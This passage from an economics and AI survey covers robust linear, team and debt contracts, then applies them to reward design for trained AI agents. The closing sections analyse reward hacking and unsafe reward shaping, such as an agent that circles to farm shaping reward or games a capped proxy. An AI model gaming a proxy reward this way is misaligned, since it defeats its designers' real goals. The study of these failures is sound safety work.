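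The same problem affects any contract that does not align the agents' interests. Interests are aligned when the agents' payments rise and fall together along a straight line, so that no agent gains from a result that costs another agent money. Dai and Toikka proved that any other contract guarantees the principal no more than paying nothing would, even when the principal can measure each agent's output separately. In standard theory, the principal would use all these measurements, but here it is enough to pay everyone according to one measure of the team's success.

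To protect the principal, the team members' interests must be aligned and their total pay must be linear in the value of output, so each agent should receive a fixed share. If the members divide all the output among themselves, as in a partnership, alignment alone implies fixed shares.

Fixed shares leave each agent with the whole cost of its own effort and only part of the benefit. Let $a$ be a list of one action for each agent, with average output $E(a)$ and costs $c_i(a_i)$, and let agent $i$ receive the share $\alpha_i$. Dai and Toikka use the function

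$$P(a)=E(a)-\sum_i\frac{c_i(a_i)}{\alpha_i}.$$

When one agent switches to another action, its payoff changes by $\alpha_i$ times the change in $P$. The combination of actions with the highest $P$ is therefore an equilibrium, since no agent can gain by switching on its own. Average output in this equilibrium is at least as high as the best value of $P$ among the known actions, because costs only reduce $P$. If the agents settle on an equilibrium at least as good for the principal as this one, as Dai and Toikka assume, the principal is guaranteed at least its share of that output.

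Peng and Tang state the resulting guarantee for the best fixed shares, when the agents also have a known way to idle at no cost:

$$\left(\sqrt{E}-\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}\right)^2,$$

as long as $\sqrt E$ is larger than the sum. Agent $i$ receives the share $\sqrt{c_i/E}$. The next table divides the work in the running example equally among more agents, keeping its total cost at 25 and its average output at 100.

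| Agents | Share of each | Total share | Guarantee with fixed shares | Guarantee with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25 | 38.2 |
| 2 | 35% | 71% | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 29% | 87% | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 25% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With four agents, the principal would have to give away all the output to rely on any of them to work, even though the work still creates a surplus of 75. A principal who can choose the team's size therefore has a strong reason to keep it small. The lottery in the last column scales all the agents' shares up or down together. Peng and Tang believe no other lottery guarantees more, but they have not proved it.

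The argument against tournaments assumes that agents may be able to interfere with one another. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, finds that the best contracts must link agents' pay even when the principal knows that they work independently. In symmetric settings where each agent either succeeds or fails, each agent's pay should rise with the other's performance.

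Linear pay can also protect a team when the principal knows all the actions but only the average output of each. For a single agent, Dütting and colleagues report that some linear contract has the highest guarantee here too. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) extends the analysis to teams and finds that non-affine contracts lead to zero effort in the worst case.

### Rewarding through a supervisor

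The principal may also deal with an organisation whose internal workings it cannot see. Walton and Carroll therefore describe the organisation only by its possible responses. Richness means that if a response is possible, so is any distribution with the same average output and at least as high an average payment. Responsiveness means that a response that was impossible under the old contract remains impossible under a new one that pays no more for it and no less for every response that was possible.

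To see why the two conditions favour linear contracts, suppose that, for the principal, the worst response to a contract $w$ produces $\mu$ on average and earns a payment of $\nu$. Richness implies that $w$ pays out no larger fraction of output for any other possible response. A contract that instead pays a fixed share $\nu/\mu$ of output pays at least as much as $w$ for every response that was possible before. It pays no more than $w$ for a diluted version of the worst response, one that sometimes produces nothing and so averages less than $\mu$.

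Responsiveness then rules out the diluted versions under the new contract. Richness rules out everything else that averages less than $\mu$, because a fixed share pays the same for all distributions with the same average. Output therefore cannot fall below $\mu$, and the principal is at least as well off as before.

Walton and Carroll apply this to a principal who pays a supervisor, who in turn pays an agent. The supervisor produces nothing, and both contracts depend only on output. Linear contracts are best for the principal if the supervisor knows all the agent's actions. They are also best if the supervisor may know more actions than the principal but still worries about others, and so maximises its own guarantee. In that case, the principal's guarantee from a single known action is

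$$\left(E^{1/3}-c^{1/3}\right)^3,$$

with a share of $(c/E)^{1/3}$. Their formulas give these results for the running example:

| Whom the principal pays | Best share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The agent directly | 50% | 25 |
| A supervisor who knows all the agent's actions | 57% | 9.7 |
| A supervisor who may know more than the principal but is also uncertain | 63% | 5.1 |

The principal loses much of its guarantee because the supervisor keeps part of the pay and cares about its own profit. A supervisor who can get some output from the agent for free may prefer that to paying for work.

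Responsiveness can fail if the principal is certain that the supervisor knows exactly the same actions as the principal. In Walton and Carroll's example, the agent can idle, produce 75 at a cost of 32, or produce 105 at a cost of 50. The best fixed share for the supervisor is two thirds, which guarantees the principal 5. The supervisor then receives 50 for an output of 75 and 70 for an output of 105, and designs the agent's pay around the action that produces 75.

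Suppose the principal still pays 70 for an output of 105 but nothing for any other output. The supervisor can now profit only from the more productive action, so it passes on about 85% of its pay instead of 80%. The stronger incentive makes the agent less willing to switch to a poor unknown action, and the principal's guarantee rises to about 5.42.

An action with a 15% chance of producing 105, and nothing otherwise, shows how this breaks Responsiveness. The agent would never choose it under the bonus but might under the two-thirds share, even though the share pays the supervisor the same as the bonus does for this action and at least as much for every other. A single agent would not react this way, but here the share's extra pay for an output of 75 changes what the supervisor offers.

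Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse. They assume a stronger form of Richness and set aside contracts that could never be best. If Responsiveness fails among the remaining contracts, then for some values the principal could place on the possible outputs, some nonlinear contract beats every linear one. In the example, the advantage is only about 8%, and it depends on the principal knowing exactly what the supervisor knows. If the supervisor might know of even one more action, which could be anything, a linear contract is best again.

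## What a linear scheme gives up, and when another shape does better

In the running example, a principal who knew every action would lose nothing by paying a fixed share. A quarter of output is just enough to make the agent work, and it leaves the principal the whole surplus of 75. The half share costs more because it is higher, not because it is linear. But when the agent has several productive actions, a principal who knows every action can often do better than with any fixed share.

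### The cost of linearity when the list is complete

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example in which the agent can produce 1 at no cost or 3 at a cost of 4/3. If the principal pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing for an output of 1, the agent produces 3 and the principal keeps 5/3. A fixed share also pays the agent for the 1 it would have produced anyway, so the share must reach two thirds before the agent produces 3. The principal then keeps 1, the same as if it had paid nothing.

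The loss can grow with the number of actions. Here is a version of their construction with four, each of which produces its output for certain:

| Output | Cost | Surplus | Lowest share at which the agent chooses it | What the principal keeps at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 99.9% | 1 |

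With any fixed share, the principal keeps at most 1. But if it pays 996.3 for an output of 1,000 and nothing for any other output, it keeps 3.7. With larger jumps in output, this figure can get arbitrarily close to 4. With $n$ actions, the optimal contract can leave the principal almost $n$ times as much as the best fixed share.

The best contract never earns the principal more than $n$ times what the best linear contract earns. At some share, the agent is indifferent between one action and the next. Switching to the next action at that share gains the agent nothing, so the whole increase in surplus goes to the principal. The increase is therefore no larger than what the principal keeps at that share, which is no larger than what it keeps at the best share. The highest surplus is the sum of at most $n$ such increases, and no contract can leave the principal more than the highest surplus.

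Dütting and colleagues also prove that the ratio grows at most with the logarithm of the range of average outputs, and at most with that of the range of costs. A large loss therefore requires many actions, a huge spread of outputs and a huge spread of costs. The light, normal and intensive work in the earlier table is far from this extreme. If these were the agent's only options besides idling, the principal could pay about 6% of output, get light work and keep 60. No contract could leave it more than 80, the surplus from intensive work.

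Having few possible outputs does not provide this protection. In another of their constructions, output is 0 or 1,000 under every action but the best one, which very rarely produces 1,001. The principal pays only for 1,001. If the best action produces it one time in a thousand, the payment has to be about 996,300. This contract captures nearly all the surplus, but only if no other action can produce 1,001. The agent would switch to an unknown, costless action that had even the slightest chance of doing so.

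Much of the loss from using a linear scheme comes from requiring that pay never fall as output rises, which many nonlinear schemes also do. The optimal contract can leave the principal almost $n-1$ times as much as the best contract that meets this requirement. In one example with six possible outputs, the optimal contract pays 3.93 for an output of 5, 2.04 for 5.1 and nothing for 5.2, so a salesperson on these terms would hide or cancel orders to earn more.

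A good linear contract is also easier to find by trial and error. The 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues reports a 2023 result by Zhu, Bates and others on a principal who offers a contract in each of many rounds and sees only the output. With linear contracts, halving the average shortfall from the best fixed share takes roughly eight times as many rounds. If the principal considers contracts of every shape and there are ten possible outputs, halving the shortfall can take about 4,000 times as many. Linear contracts need fewer rounds because a share slightly above the best one costs the principal only slightly more. With a general contract, only some combinations of small adjustments are sure to cost the principal so little.

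### Knowing only the averages

The second main result of Dütting and colleagues concerns a principal who knows which actions the agent can take and each action's cost and average output, but nothing else about how output is distributed. The agent knows the full distributions. Here too, some linear contract has the highest guarantee.

If the principal in the running example knows only that work costs 25 and produces 100 on average, the bonus of 100 for an output of 200 now guarantees nothing, because work might produce exactly 100 every time and never earn the bonus. A quarter share of output pays the agent 25 on average whatever the distribution, so the agent works and the principal keeps 75 on average.

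*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* has a short proof for the case of a single measure of output:

1. Take any contract, and suppose that every action produces either 0 or the highest possible output, with whatever probabilities give the right average.
2. Draw a straight line through the payments at those two outputs. The agent earns the same from the line as from the original contract, so it takes the same action and the principal gets the same payoff.
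3. The principal's payoff from the line depends only on averages, so it is the same under every other distribution. The original contract's worst case is therefore no better than the line.
4. Removing any constant payment saves the principal money without changing what the agent does. If the line slopes downwards, paying nothing is at least as good.

The worst case in this proof comes from bad distributions for actions the principal already knows, rather than from a bad action as in Carroll's. With known averages, the best fixed share for the known actions also has the best guarantee, which is not true in Carroll's model. An economist is therefore justified in computing that share from averages alone. But the theorem does not cover actions missing from the list. For example, a quarter share still fails against the costless 1% chance of 200.

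The result also differs from that of Dumav and Khan, who find a higher, square-root share when the principal does not know how much the agent knows about the odds.

The proof with two extreme outputs does not work when the principal measures several tasks, because the outputs no longer lie on a single line with a top and a bottom. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* uses a different argument. For each level of effort across the tasks, it subtracts the agent's cost from the most the contract could pay on average, given the average results. Where this difference is largest, a plane touches the contract's pay from above, with slopes equal to the marginal costs of effort. This plane is itself a contract, and it induces that level of effort.

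Suppose the results of this effort always fall where the plane and the original contract pay the same. The original contract never pays more than the plane, so the agent makes the same choice under both, and the principal does no better with the original. The best contract then pays a fixed rate for each measured task. The argument requires each further unit of effort to cost the agent more than the last.

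In *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025), a seller who knows only bounds on the mean of the buyer's valuation loses nothing in the worst case by using a linear payment rule.

### An agent who can reshape risk

*Managerial Incentives* (Diamond, 1995), the working-paper version of the 1998 article, does not rely on a worst case. The agent can choose any distribution with a given average, which is equivalent to having access to every fair gamble and every fair insurance policy.

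Suppose output can be 0, 100 or 200. Effort costs the agent 12 and raises average output from 60 to 120. The table gives the cheapest way to induce effort with each of four contracts.

| Contract | Payment | Chance of earning it with effort | Chance without effort | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 20% of output | – | – | 24 |
| Bonus at 200 only | 40 | 60% | 30% | 24 |
| Bonus for any positive output | 30 | 100% | 60% | 30 |
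| Bonus at 100 only | 60 | 80% | 60% | 48 |

An agent who makes no effort will still arrange its output to collect the bonus as often as possible. It can produce 100 up to 60% of the time, so a bonus at 100 rewards idleness nearly as well as effort and has to be large to induce effort. Diamond proves that no contract induces effort more cheaply than the fixed share. But the bonus at 200, the top output, costs the same, so this argument doesn't show that the principal should prefer the fixed share.

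Insurance is harder for the agent to get than gambles, because the agent must arrange it before knowing the result. If the agent can only gamble, the fixed share is still as cheap as any contract, provided that higher outputs are always stronger evidence of effort. Without this condition, a bonus for a middling output can be the unique best contract. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-taking Agent* (2020), Daniel Barron, George Georgiadis and Jeroen Swinkels studied a similar agent who can add noise to output at no cost. This agent has a reason to gamble wherever pay rises at an increasing rate, so the principal avoids paying that way. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, a linear contract is then optimal.

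Diamond's other result concerns managers whose choices matter far more than the cost of their effort. Suppose that without effort, output is 100 half the time and 0 otherwise. With effort, the agent can choose any probability $g$ of producing 100, and the probability of producing 200 is then $(1-g^2)/2$. A fixed share would pay half as much for 100 as for 200. The best contract pays about 17% as much for 100 as for 200 if effort costs 50, 43% if it costs 10, and 49% if it costs 1.

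Paying little for an output of 100 lowers the cost of inducing effort, because an idle agent only ever produces 100. But it also makes the agent put too much weight on reaching 200. The resulting loss is proportional to the output at stake, and the saving is proportional to the cost of effort, so the best contract approaches a straight line as the cost of effort falls relative to output.

This works only if the agent can shift the probability of each output separately. If a single choice shifts them all together, the principal can leave that choice undistorted and still design the rest of the contract around effort. The same reasoning applies to pay that depends on competitors' performance. If a manager can change how closely the firm's results follow the industry's, such pay leads the manager to sacrifice profit to look better against competitors.

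The three arguments for linear pay start from quite different knowledge:

| Source | What the principal knows | What it does not know | What linear pay achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll | Some actions, in full detail | Which other actions exist | The highest guarantee, at a share above the full-information one |
| Dütting and colleagues | Every action's cost and average output | How output varies around the average | The highest guarantee, at the full-information share |
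| Diamond, with gambles and insurance | The averages, and that the agent can reach any distribution with the same average | Nothing that matters | The lowest cost of inducing effort, tied with other contracts |

### Searching favours debt

The agent in these models acts once. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) changes only this part of Carroll's model. Its agent investigates projects one at a time, pays a cost to learn what each is worth, and then presents the best result to the principal. The principal knows one of the projects and applies the maxmin criterion to the rest.

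Whether another project is worth investigating depends on what the agent already has. If the best result so far is $r$, a project with cost $c$ is worth trying as long as its expected improvement on $r$ exceeds $c$. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that the efficient order of search follows from the value of $r$ at which the two are equal,

$$E\left[\max(y-r,\,0)\right]=c .$$

Suppose that work is the known project in the running example. A result of 200 improves on 100 by 100 and occurs a quarter of the time, so the expected improvement on 100 is 25, which equals the cost. Therefore $r$ is 100. Durandard and colleagues prove that the principal should keep the first 100 of output and give the agent everything above it. They call this a debt contract because the agent is like a borrower who owes 100.

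At outputs of 0, 100 and 200, this contract pays the same as the bonus of 100 that was worthless in Carroll's model. Here it guarantees the principal 75, the entire surplus. The next table compares it with two fixed shares.

| Contract | Payoff if work is the only project | With a costless 1% chance of 200 added | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 100 | 75 | 75.25 | 75 |
| Quarter share | 75 | 75.75 | 0 |
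| Half share | 50 | 50.5 | 33.3 |

An agent who must choose a single action takes the long shot instead of working. If the agent can search, the principal no longer needs to fear gambles, because the agent tries the long shot first and goes on to work if it fails.

A safe, mediocre project can now end the search too early. Under the half share, an agent with a result of 66.7 can collect 33.3 by stopping. Working would raise its pay by 25 on average and cost it 25. If its result is slightly above 66.7, the agent stops, and the principal gets about 33.3. No other fixed share guarantees the principal more. Under the debt contract, the agent earns nothing from a mediocre result, so it keeps looking. It stops early only if it already has a result above 100, and then the principal collects its full 100.

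Many other contracts have the same guarantee. In this example, a contract is optimal if it never pays the agent more than the output above 75 and work earns the agent 25 on average. The principal could, for instance, keep the first 75 and give the agent 57% of the rest. Details the basic model omits can determine which one to use. If the agent can try the same project repeatedly, as with exploratory drilling, only pure debt is optimal. A cap on pay suits an agent who dislikes risk. If the principal must also make an effort, it should keep some of the output above the debt.

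Lotteries raised the guarantee from 25 to 38.2 when the agent acted once, but they cannot help here because the debt contract already secures the whole surplus. A principal who knows several projects cannot generally secure the whole surplus, but the best contract still pays the agent nothing for low results.

### When unknown actions cannot be arbitrarily bad

Debt can also do better than a linear scheme when the agent acts only once, if the principal can rule out the worst actions. In *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, Antić (2021) considers an investor who finances an entrepreneur's project, which yields a profit of 0, 1/2 or 1. With the known technology, effort $e$ between 0 and 1 costs the entrepreneur $e^2/2$ and produces a profit of 1/2 with probability $2e/3$ and a profit of 1 with probability $e^2/3$. Antić looks for the contract that is best for the entrepreneur among those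 that guarantee the investor an average return of 1/48.

| What the investor considers possible | Best contract | Effort | Entrepreneur's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the known technology | Investor gets 0.03 if profit is 1/2 and nothing if it is 1 | 0.93 | 0.145 |
| Other technologies, with at most a 5/6 chance of zero profit | Investor gets the first 1/8 of profit | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| Any other technology | Investor gets 25% of profit | 0.50 | 0.0625 |

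The first contract motivates the entrepreneur best, but the investor would get almost nothing if the entrepreneur had an unexpectedly good technology that usually yields 1. A fixed share removes this risk and every other, but the entrepreneur works less hard. In the middle case, the investor knows that profit will be positive at least a sixth of the time, so a debt of 1/8 brings in at least 1/48, and the entrepreneur keeps all profit above 1/8.

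Antić proves that debt is optimal when no unknown technology can be worse than the known one, provided more effort always shifts the odds towards higher profits. If there is no limit on how bad the unknown technologies can be, a fixed share is optimal. Between these extremes, mixtures of debt and shares can be best.

*Robust Contracts* (Antić and Georgiadis, 2026) considers a principal that knows how the agent responded to certain earlier contracts, but not what the agent's actions cost or what else it could do. The contract with the highest guarantee is a mixture of the earlier contracts and one that gives the agent all the output. If there was only one earlier contract, the principal should keep it, whatever its shape.

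The principal knows what the old contract yields, as long as the agent's options have not changed since. The principal could refund part of its profit to the agent, which moves the contract towards giving the agent all the output. The agent would then switch actions only if the switch raised the principal's profit before the refund. In the worst case, though, the agent doesn't switch, and the refund is wasted.

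### Is the worst case the right test?

The choice of shape therefore depends on which cases the principal admits, and so does the size of the share. Suppose that in Carroll's model the principal is sure that no unknown action cheaper than work produces more than a certain amount on average. The best fixed share then changes as follows:

| Limit on the average output of cheaper unknown actions | Best fixed share | Guarantee |
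|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 72 |
| 25 | 33% | 67 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 |
| 60 | 62.5% | 37.5 |
| None | 50% | 25 |

The main complaint about the maxmin criterion is that it ranks schemes only by their worst case. A principal who thinks that any unknown shortcut would be a poor one therefore gives up a lot by paying half.

Another complaint is that the lowest payoff is only one way to score a contract. For a seller setting a price, *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) compares it with regret, which is the gap between the actual result and the best possible one, and with the ratio of those two results. In one setting, a pricing rule chosen for its worst-case revenue could guarantee at most 58% relative performance across the criteria, and a rule chosen for its regret at most 44%. Contracts are less sensitive to the criterion in at least one case, since Chassang's ratio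 criterion and Carroll's guarantee select the same half share in the running example.

The criterion also ignores outcomes outside the worst case. If the searching agent could pay up front, the principal could sell it the job for 75 and match the debt contract's guarantee. But the sale would never bring in more than 75, while the debt contract sometimes does. Durandard and colleagues therefore prefer debt, a choice the guarantee alone can't justify.

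Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, call a guarantee robust if it still nearly holds for beliefs just outside the set that the designer allowed for. Many published guarantees fail this test. For example, if a seller knows only that the median buyer values a good at 100, the maxmin price is 100, which brings in at least 50 on average. But if the median is really 99.99, every buyer might value the good at 99.99, and the seller would earn nothing.

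Ball and Kattwinkel re-examine moral hazard, among other problems, and their test is easy to apply to Carroll's guarantee. The guarantee passes because the formula $(1-\alpha)(\alpha E-c)/\alpha$ changes smoothly with the output and cost of the known action. If work costs 25.1 rather than 25, for example, the half share still guarantees 24.9.

Two of the other optimal contracts, the quarter share for a principal who knows only averages and the debt of 100 for a searching agent, fail because they leave the agent with nothing to gain from working. If work cost 25.1, the agent would idle and the principal could get nothing. Giving the agent a small gain from working fixes both contracts. For example, lowering the debt from 100 to 96 gives the agent a surplus of 3 from working and still guarantees the principal 72.

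Ball and Kattwinkel attribute the fragility they find to rules that fit one worst case too exactly. Carroll's linear contract does not arise this way, because no single set of actions is the worst for every contract. As a remedy, Ball and Kattwinkel slightly widen the set of admitted beliefs in every direction. For Carroll's principal, this has much the same effect as using the lowest plausible output and the highest plausible cost in the formula. Neither precaution helps if the agent cannot perform the known action at all.

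Defenders of the worst-case approach do not claim that principals are, or should be, this pessimistic. In a later survey that Dütting and colleagues quote, Carroll values his result because it shows that a principal who knows very little can still secure a minimum payoff. A principal who has some idea of the odds can still use the formula to check how badly a proposed share could turn out. Durandard and colleagues add that the alternative, assigning probabilities to the unknown projects, is often unusable. Their search problem then becomes generally intractable, and the cases that economists can solve tend to give answers that depend on the specific assumptions made.

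This answers the objection about pessimism better than the one about sensitivity. Durandard and colleagues agree that natural changes to the admitted cases are likely to change the best contract, and their model is an example. A fixed share suits a salesperson who commits to one approach for the year, much like Carroll's agent. But a laboratory that can test one compound after another and submit the best is closer to the agent in Durandard and colleagues' model. A share of every result, even a modest one, would encourage the laboratory to stop testing too soon.

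## Turning a contract into a reward function

Every scheme so far divides output between two parties, so the principal has to give up some output to motivate the agent. A designer who trains an AI agent pays nothing to reward it, because the reward is just a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the agent. Most of the theory about the size of the agent's share therefore no longer applies, but much of the theory about the shape of the reward function still does.

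### What corresponds to what

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, treat the developer or user of a language model as the principal and the model as the agent. The model's hidden action is a probability distribution over possible responses, which is close to Carroll's definition of an action.

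| Contract model | Reinforcement learning | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Reward | The designer gives nothing up |
| Action | A policy and the results it tends to produce | Training may never find some policies |
| Cost of an action | Whatever else training penalises, such as time or energy | The designer usually sets the penalties |
| Known actions | Behaviour the designer has seen, for example in demonstrations | Training may not reproduce it |
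| Output | The measured result | It may not be what the designer wants |
| Floor under the agent's pay | None | Rewards can be negative |
| The agent's outside offer | None | The agent cannot turn the job down |

Stanczak and colleagues compare a model that fails to converge on the desired response to an agent that rejects the contract. But a worker who rejects a contract goes elsewhere, while a designer can change the reward and restart training after a failed run.

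Unlike an employee's pay, an agent's reward can be negative, which helps the designer whenever results can be negative. Suppose an employee on a half share finds a costless gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing 200. The employee collects 100 after a gain and pays nothing after a loss, so the gamble is worth 50 to the employee, compared with 25 for working. The employer loses 50 on average. A reward function can penalize losses at the same rate as it rewards gains. The gamble then earns the agent nothing on average, so the agent works.

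Constants need more care in a reward function than in a contract. A fixed salary doesn't affect which action an employee chooses. But if an AI agent can influence when its task ends, a fixed reward for every step gives it a reason to prolong the task, and a fixed penalty for every step gives it a reason to finish sooner.

### What remains when reward is free

The bounds below adapt Carroll's argument to rewards that the designer does not have to pay for, and they are not a published result. Suppose training maximises average reward minus penalties, and the reward is $\alpha y$, where $y$ is the measured output. Suppose also that the designer has seen a policy with average output $E$ and penalty $c$.

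As in Carroll's proof, the known policy sets a minimum, so the average reward must be at least $\alpha E-c$. Average reward is $\alpha$ times average output. Average output is therefore at least

$$E-\frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

If the designer has seen several policies, the one with the highest value of this expression sets the minimum. In the running example, where work produces 100 on average and costs 25, the bound depends on the scale of the reward as follows:

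| Scale of the reward, α | Average output is at least |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 |
| 10 | 97.5 |
| 100 | 99.75 |

At a scale of one half, the worst case is the same as under Carroll's half share, but the designer keeps all 50, while Carroll's principal keeps only 25. Raising the scale always improves the bound, so there is no best value of $\alpha$. Carroll's square root came from a tradeoff between better incentives and the output given away, which doesn't arise here because the designer gives away no output.

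The scale also determines which known behaviour the designer can rely on. The agent in the earlier example can do light work (output 64, cost 4), normal work or intensive work (output 144, cost 64). A principal who pays for results should offer a quarter share and rely on light work. A designer who sets the scale at 10 can rely on intensive work, which guarantees an output of at least 137.6. The designer has no reason to settle for the lowest-cost useful behaviour unless it cares about what the penalties measure.

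If the penalty is the designer's own electricity bill, the designer wants output minus cost, so the right scale for output is 1. At a scale of 10, the agent would use electricity worth 10 to produce one more unit of output worth 1. At a scale of 1, the agent maximises exactly what the designer values, and the designer is guaranteed 75. This is the rental contract from the start of the theory, without the fee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly interpret giving an AI "property rights" as giving it the reward function that goes with the ultimate proceeds of its work.

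Free rewards also remove the difficulty with teams. When four agents split the cost of 25 equally, the principal in Dai and Toikka's model could not rely on any of them to work without giving away all the output. A designer can instead credit each agent with the whole output. If the agents then settle on an equilibrium at least as good as the one in Dai and Toikka's argument, average output at a scale of 1 is at least 75, as with a single agent.

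### Shape still matters

A larger reward makes up for a small scale, but it cannot make up for a bad shape. Suppose a reward function gives nothing for zero output, and let $s$ be the highest ratio of reward to output at any level. Reward never exceeds $s$ times output, so

$$\text{average output}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{average reward}}{s}.$$

The next table applies this to five rules. In the fourth column, $s$ is 1 and the cost of 25 counts in full. In the last column, the reward is so large that the cost is negligible.

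| Reward rule | Reward at 100 | Reward at 200 | Minimum average output, cost counted | Minimum average output, cost negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to output | 100 | 200 | 75 | 100 |
| Half the rate above 100 | 100 | 150 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Any positive output, or a cap at 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Four times as much for 200 as for 100 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 75 |
| Only at 200 | 0 | 200 | 25 | 50 |

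A cap at 100 and a fixed reward for any positive output share a row because they are the same rule when output can only be 0, 100 or 200. Working earns this reward three quarters of the time. An agent that instead produces 100 three quarters of the time and never produces 200 earns just as much, but average output falls from 100 to 75. If only an output of 200 is rewarded, the agent can produce 0 whenever it would have produced 100 and lose no reward, so average output can fall to 50. Multiplying either reward by a million would not prevent these drops in output.

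No reward function can guarantee more than 100 here, since the agent may have no better action than work. The proportional reward guarantees 100, so a lottery over reward functions can't improve on it. Because work sometimes produces each of the three outputs, a reward function of any other shape guarantees less.

A designer who can measure what it wants, and who loses nothing by giving reward, should reward that quantity. This result is much easier than Carroll's. As with pay, a reward that always increases with output can still be a poor choice if it is nonlinear. If chance played no part and costs were negligible, any strictly increasing reward would lead the agent to the highest output it could reach.

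### Which extra rewards are safe?

Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take a long time to learn anything. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that must reach a goal. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a total of 1. With no discounting, the bicycle can then earn more by circling for ever than by reaching the goal.

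The remedy is to take the 3 back when the bicycle moves away. A step forward and a step back then cost 2 in total, as they did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, made this idea general. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$ the agent can be in. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, they add

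$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later.

Adding up these extra rewards over a whole run shows why they are harmless. The potential of each state enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The discounting makes the two cancel exactly, so with $\gamma<1$ and a bounded potential the total is

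$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

This depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's score changes by the same amount and the best policies remain the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which is useful because training seldom finds an exact optimum.

The theorem also has a converse, restated in *Robusta* (2021). If an added reward does not have this form, then for some dynamics and some original reward, no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it. For example, suppose there is no discounting, and the added rewards for going from A to B and then to the end sum to 10 more than the added reward for going from A straight to the end. No potential could produce this difference, because under a potential the total depends only on the endpoints. If these are the only two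 routes and the direct one earns 5 more under the original reward, then the detour earns 5 more with the addition, and the agent takes it. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the condition in a form that is easy to check: without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero.

A designer can safely add a potential to the reward or multiply the whole reward by a positive number. Both changes turn the agent's total score $G$ into an affine function of itself, $kG+b$, with the same $k$ and $b$ for every policy from a given start. The reason safe changes are affine also resembles Carroll's reasoning. His principal doesn't know which actions the agent has, and the designer doesn't know where the agent's moves may lead. In both cases, for any departure from a straight line, one can construct an environment in which it gives the agent a bad incentive. A potential also gives the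 agent nothing extra for taking a roundabout route to the same place, just as a constant commission gives a salesperson nothing extra for moving a sale to another month.

The converse is a worst-case result over both the dynamics and the original reward, so an addition without a potential may be harmless in the designer's own task. Ng, Harada and Russell write that changes not based on a potential may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made". For a known task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

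Knowing a little about the task may not give the designer more safe additions to choose from, however. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) considers a designer who knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each move is. Potentials are still the only safe additions if, whenever a state can lead to two different states, the agent has different actions that can lead to them. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) extends the theorem to agents that learn as they go, by letting the potential depend on everything the agent has seen.

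If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the last state does not cancel, and an agent can raise its score by stopping in a state with a high potential. The cancellation also relies on the potential staying fixed. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods, many of which change the reward during training, and says it is still unclear how the speed of these changes affects the stability of learning.

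### When can a proxy not be hacked?

Ng, Harada and Russell begin with the right reward and ask what a designer may add to it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, begin with two reward functions, one that measures what the designer wants and one that serves as a proxy. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

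$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total scores under the two functions. In other words, the pair is hackable if moving from one policy to another can improve the proxy while making the true result worse. The definition does not require the agent to find the best policy. Skalse and colleagues chose it because training is unpredictable and often ends somewhere short of the optimum.

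The paper sets aside two uninteresting cases: trivial proxies, which score all policies equally, and equivalent reward functions, which rank all policies in the same order. Its first theorem says that any two unhackable, non-trivial reward functions are equivalent on any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all small variations on it. This covers the set of all policies and the set of policies that score within a given margin of the best.

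A small version of the running example shows why. The agent has three buttons, which always produce 0, 100 and 200 respectively, and it can press them with any probabilities. If it presses the second with probability $p$ and the third with probability $q$, average output is $100p+200q$. A reward equal to output but capped at 100 averages $100p+100q$. If the agent then raises $p$ by 0.15 and lowers $q$ by 0.10, average output falls by 5 but average reward rises by 5.

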